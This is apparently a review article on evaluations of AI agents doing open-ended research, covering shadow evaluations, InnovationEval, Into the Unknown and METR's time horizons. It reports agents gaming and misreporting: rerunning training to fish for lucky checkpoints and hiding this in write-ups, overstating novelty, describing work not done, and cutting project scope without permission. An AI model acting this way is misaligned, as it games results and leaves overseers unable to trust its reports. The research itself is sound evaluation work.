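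Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in August 2026, that such acceptances are weak evidence. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. For example, if each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and only 125 are accepted by both, each accepts 125 that the other rejects, so they disagree on 250 papers, a quarter of the total.

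Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, someone who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. The agent gets the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and writes its own paper on it. The people who wrote the original, who have spent months on the question, then review the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

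The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. *Personas*, by a team including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about stable patterns in how language models behave, such as a cheerful or cautious manner. The agent had to find out whether changes to a model's weights could control these traits separately. It had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and a test on a behaviour it hadn't trained the model to show.

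*TabPFN*, led by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models lose accuracy when new data differ from the examples they were given, and the correct answers often arrive too late to reveal the problem. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data change harmlessly, and explain why the method works specifically for this kind of model.

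The papers' authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets they thought sufficient. Each agent had $3,000 in credits for running the model, additional credits for GPUs, full web access, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. They could check their remaining time and money at any moment and delegate work to subagents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions. One subagent acted as a conference reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The agents could also use three outside AI review tools. Apart from routine setup, people intervened three times, to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and request a more readable rewrite.

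### Working experiments and rejected papers

The reviewers rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did much better at engineering than at research. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. The scaffold bug was the only technical obstacle the agents couldn't overcome. Before the runs, nine of the 11 coauthors who answered a survey question had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

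David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected mainly to the choice of experiments. The agent had picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) for no clear reason. It trained a model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mostly by counting words from a list associated with it. A model trained on formal text will use formal words, so a high count is weak evidence that its personality has changed. The agent also conceded that changing the weights worked no better than an existing way of steering models once both had the same capacity, which left little reason to use the new method.

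Nguyen objected mainly to the TabPFN paper's reasoning. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen called this "proof by example". The experimental results were probably right, since in Nguyen's experience those signals don't work, but they couldn't support such a general conclusion.

Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also found one result potentially interesting: training a model to imitate only the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more generally, although earlier work on harmful training data might have suggested it would.

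### Ambitious ideas dropped within ten hours

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an accompanying essay by Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), reports that the researchers spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. According to the logs, both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours.

The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three candidate methods. Its first method gave some basic positive results, so it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had also aimed to show that the trained traits would carry over to other behaviours, but dropped this goal after an early test found no effect. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. Although it had more than 100 hours left, it then set out to argue that the alarm it was supposed to build was impossible, and did not change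 direction again.

Both agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Small tests often miss real effects. If a method improves results by half a standard deviation, a standard significance test comparing 20 examples with the method and 20 without it would detect the improvement only about a third of the time. The agents also tended to test their most ambitious idea first, so dropping ideas after one weak test often meant losing the best ones early.

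Kirgis and colleagues had seen this problem in trial runs and tried to prevent it. The scaffold blocked the agents from writing their papers for the first 48 hours, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still settled on an approach too early.

The agents also had plenty of resources left. The Personas agent used just over a third of its model credits, and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

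The reviewing subagent didn't recommend acceptance in any of 15 rounds. It was more lenient than the human experts, usually giving a "weak reject", but it noticed many of the same faults, including the hand-picked traits. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The reviews mixed serious and minor faults, and the agents treated both as about equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Fei and colleagues similarly found that agents noticed serious flaws in their own work and reported their conclusions anyway.

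The agents could have given the question to a new subagent with no record of the failed attempts. They often used subagents for other jobs but rarely to start over. Fresh starts had worked well on RE-Bench, where METR arranged them and the agents didn't have to recognise when they needed one.

Some of this may have been due to the assignment, which required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that the project had failed. That could explain why the TabPFN agent wrote up a negative result, but not why it gave up on a positive one with four days left.

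Kirgis and colleagues found no attempts to hide or misrepresent data. Subagents misreported results in five cases, and the main agent caught all five. The Personas agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method that overturned its main claim. The agents were therefore fairly good at judging whether an individual result was true, but much worse at judging whether the project was worth continuing in its current form.

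### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

The scaffold bug could have caused some of these failures. When the bug crashed a session, the scaffold restarted the agent with its project files and a short summary, so the agent lost some of what it had learned. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the bug mattered much, because the two papers were about equally poor despite the difference in restarts.

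A repeat of the TabPFN task gives better evidence. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, with the same time and money. Whenever the agent stopped early, the scaffold ran another copy of the model to review the paper and prompted the agent to continue.

The second agent also ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution and submitted a poorly formatted paper. It had the opposite budgeting problem to the first agent, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left when it began testing a candidate solution on a larger scale. It did find a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or between groups, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

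The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was the sole cause, at least of the TabPFN result. Other changes helped only a little. Trial runs with Opus 4.8's extra reasoning turned off gave worse literature reviews and less readable papers. The researchers also had the stronger Fable 5 study the trial runs and redesign the scaffold, but it made broad changes based on single examples and didn't fix the main problems.

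### How much two rejections can show

Two papers can't give a reliable failure rate. Even if agents could produce an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions, they would fail on both of two randomly chosen questions about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The logs are more informative than the number of failures, because the same mistakes appeared in each run.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. Africa's criticism that the agent had missed the point of the original paper was partly a complaint that it had chosen a different project. But many of the reviewers' objections don't depend on taste. A few failed signals don't prove that no signal works, and anyone can check whether a word count is a circular measure. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, and blind reviewers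 could read at least the paper whose original is now public.

The study shows that the agents' papers weren't good enough to publish, but it also lacks a human baseline under the same conditions, so it doesn't show whether a person would have made better choices. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time, and an expert new to the question might not have produced an acceptable paper in six days either. Still, the unused budgets make it harder to blame the failures on the deadline alone.

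A repeat with newer models might turn out differently, since in TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental compute more efficiently than human experts, while Opus 4.8 did not. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't properly test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models still have trouble with some ordinary professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

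The coauthors disagree about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity, since they started with reasonable ideas but couldn't think of new ones when those failed. Others blame "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents committed to early conclusions and couldn't use evidence against them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are on the study's core team, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They acknowledge that this view could have affected how the team designed and interpreted the study.

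A fresh agent that takes over halfway through, with the data but not the first agent's conclusions, should find a better direction if the problem is lock-in, but get stuck too if the model lacks creativity. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on benchmark tasks, where losing the earlier experience usually hurt but sometimes helped the agent abandon a mistake. Nobody has run this experiment on an open-ended project. The reviewers' praise for the first hypotheses slightly favours lock-in, because it shows that the model could produce sensible ideas when it had no earlier results to stick to.

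### InnovationEval: can agents match a published discovery?

InnovationEval, from Epoch AI, has a measurable goal but leaves the approach open. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a method for further training a language model that would beat a strong existing method. The human comparison was a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had to think of a technique, implement it, test it and decide when to stop.

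Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, 75 times the GPU time for an attempt in TasteVal. Neither model had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper in training. Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper, and gave Fable 5 its text in a separate run.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Fable 5 | None | No real gain |
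| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | Highest score of any agent, from a partial version of SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it |
| Fable 5 | The paper's full text | Still below the original result |

People had to inspect the work to get these results. Sol's method initially seemed to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar running times and excluded improvements that didn't come from a better technique, which reduced the figure to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

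Both agents had also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Fable 5 wrote in its log that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It barely mentioned the reruns in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A program that recorded only the final score would have counted the lucky runs as progress. Both agents also made the techniques seem newer than they were in their write-ups.

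Even when given the text of the SDPO paper, Fable 5 couldn't match the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains an obstacle, as well as thinking of them. Garikaparthi and colleagues had found much the same in ResearchGym when they gave GPT-5 the main idea behind each missing method.

Fable 5.1's failure is harder to classify. It started to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. If the code had a bug, this began as a failure of execution. But the model's training data probably included the SDPO paper, which was good reason to trust the method. A researcher who had read the paper would normally suspect the code first, so abandoning SDPO was also a strategic mistake.

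Owen and Bye describe these as early results and plan to extend the evaluation, which so far covers one successful discovery. Researchers publish methods that worked, and nobody knows how many other teams spent similar compute and found nothing. No person attempted the same assignment with 3,000 GPU-hours either. Reaching 15% of SDPO's gain therefore doesn't mean that an agent is 15% as good as a typical researcher. The design also becomes outdated quickly, because newer models are likely to have been trained on the paper whose method they are asked to rediscover.

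### Into the Unknown: conditions set by scientists

Reviewers can judge more consistently if they decide in advance what a good answer must show. For *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues worked with ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, who proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. The resulting 15 problems cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry, and all can be done on a computer.

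In some problems, the goal is a better result on a known measure. About half of all the problems are exploratory. One example is finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. For that problem, the agent must choose which kinds of noise to simulate, at what levels, and what counts as useless output. The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, so it doesn't have to guess what the scientist wants.

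Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem. They had no time limit. If an agent stopped before finishing, the researchers relaunched it, up to five times. A paper took about 14 hours on average. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then checked whether each paper was honest, complete and good enough to meet the scientist's conditions.

None of the 135 papers passed all three tests. Of these, 114 failed the honesty test, mostly because they described work the agents hadn't done, didn't match the agents' code, or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty test on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it.

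The grading is strict because a paper must meet every condition. A paper with an independent 98% chance of meeting each of 40 conditions would meet them all only 45% of the time. So even with a total of zero passes, some of the papers could be respectable. The judge is the same model as the agent that did best on honesty, so bias toward its own output could have affected that ranking. No scientists attempted the problems under these rules, so the human pass rate is unknown.

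The logs give more direct evidence about the choice of approach. Lee and colleagues found that agents checked their own work too leniently, didn't abandon failing approaches, and reduced the scope of the project without permission. The first two problems also appeared in the shadow evaluations. The agents knew all the conditions from the start, so they can't have failed simply because they misunderstood what the scientists wanted.

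The two studies used different standards for honesty, so their results seem to conflict. *Into the Unknown* fails a paper for any number that doesn't match the logs, even if the cause was carelessness, and Opus 4.8 failed the honesty test on all 15 of its papers. Kirgis and colleagues used the same model but were looking for deception, and they found no deliberate misrepresentation. Their main agent also had instructions to double-check the subagents' work, which is how it caught the five false reports.

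### METR's tests of checkable and uncheckable work

METR's update of 20 November 2026 covers tasks with checkable answers and tasks that require human judgment. Kinniment and colleagues mainly measure the checkable tasks with a time horizon, which converts success rates into hours of human work.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR in March 2025. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, including those in RE-Bench, and recorded which tasks each model could complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

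$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 27-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 1 would succeed on 75% of nine-hour tasks, 50% of 27-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for 27 hours, or can reliably do three days of an expert's work.

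The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. In METR's original data, horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or a little over threefold a year.

The length of the longest tasks is uncertain. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. An error of this size would affect the estimated horizon more than its growth rate. If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, the true horizon would be half as long, but models would make up the difference in 3.6 months. The choice of tasks is a larger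 problem because it somewhat affects the growth rate.

In the November update, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This is a large change from RE-Bench in 2024, where experts were ahead after eight hours.

METR also gave models tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

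The claim that none of the designs were useful needs some caution because it comes from a summary of another outlet's account. The same article gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, while METR gives seven. The count of useful designs could also stay at zero even if models produced much better designs than earlier models did, as long as METR still wouldn't want to run them. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

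### Are open-ended tasks harder, or only longer?

The length of the projects could also explain the rejections in the shadow evaluations, without any special weakness in judgment. The original researchers worked on their papers for months. If the question given to the agent would take one researcher 500 hours, roughly three months of full-time work, then on the curve above a model with a 27-hour time horizon would succeed about 5% of the time, even if the task had a checkable answer.

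The logs are evidence against project length as the full explanation. If the project were too long, agents should have run short of time or money, but two of the three main runs ended with most of the model credits unspent. The worst decisions also came in the first ten hours. METR's evaluation-design task might be a better test if it took people only a few hours, since failure would be harder to blame on length. A direct test would give agents and people both open-ended tasks and checkable tasks, matched by how long they take experts.

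If length is the main obstacle, agents should be able to do such projects within a few years, provided that horizons keep doubling every few months. Going from 27 hours to 500 takes a little over four doublings, or about 15 months at the reported rate. But if the obstacle is the lack of a checkable answer, faster progress on coding may not help much, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check whether the model succeeded, and no program can do this for a choice of research direction.

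Kapoor and Narayanan use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain why the remaining work could matter so much. If AI speeds up a fraction $f$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole project becomes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If AI does 70% of a project 100 times as fast and the other 30% takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 3.3 times as fast. The 30% is an assumed figure, not an estimate of how large the remaining part is. Much progress in AI comes from making existing systems more efficient, which is easy to measure and which agents already do well.

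### What expert judgment adds, and how far experts agree

In the TabPFN run, a reviewer noticed problems that an automatic scorer would have missed. After giving up on the model's internal signals, the agent proposed a simpler alarm that used only the model's predictions. The alarm beat two published methods, Detectron and D3M, on artificial data, so a benchmark that scored alarms on those data would have counted it as a success. Nguyen recognised it as essentially an existing method and pointed out that its score fell from 0.76 on artificial data to 0.60 on real data, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. Nguyen also asked why the agent had written its own version of D3M when the original code was public, since a weak copy would be easier to beat.

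Experts often give the same submission different scores, which an automatic scorer would not do. The safety researchers in TASTE often disagreed about proposals until they had discussed them. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Even after discussion, agreement was only 68% on the preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about, though it was higher for pairs of proposals with clearly different scores.

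Experts may also favour work like their own. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) surveyed 6,749 scientists, who rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. They preferred ideas that resembled theirs, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. This is a reason to discount the praise for the agents' first hypotheses in the shadow evaluations, since the reviewers themselves had noticed that these resembled their own work. This preference could also make reviewers undervalue an agent that found a good but unfamiliar approach.

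Replacing the experts with language models doesn't solve the problem yet. Evans found that leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings, although a small model trained on those ratings did considerably better. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers rejected both bad papers, but Kirgis and colleagues had no good paper to compare, so they couldn't tell whether the reviewers could recognise one or would simply reject everything.

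Disagreement among experts matters little when a paper scores 1 or 2 out of 6, because another reviewer would probably reject it too. It will matter more if agents start producing papers near the acceptance threshold, where one reviewer could easily give a 3 and another a 4. Averaging several reviews would help, but a shadow evaluation can draw only on the people who wrote the original paper (seven for Personas and four for TabPFN).
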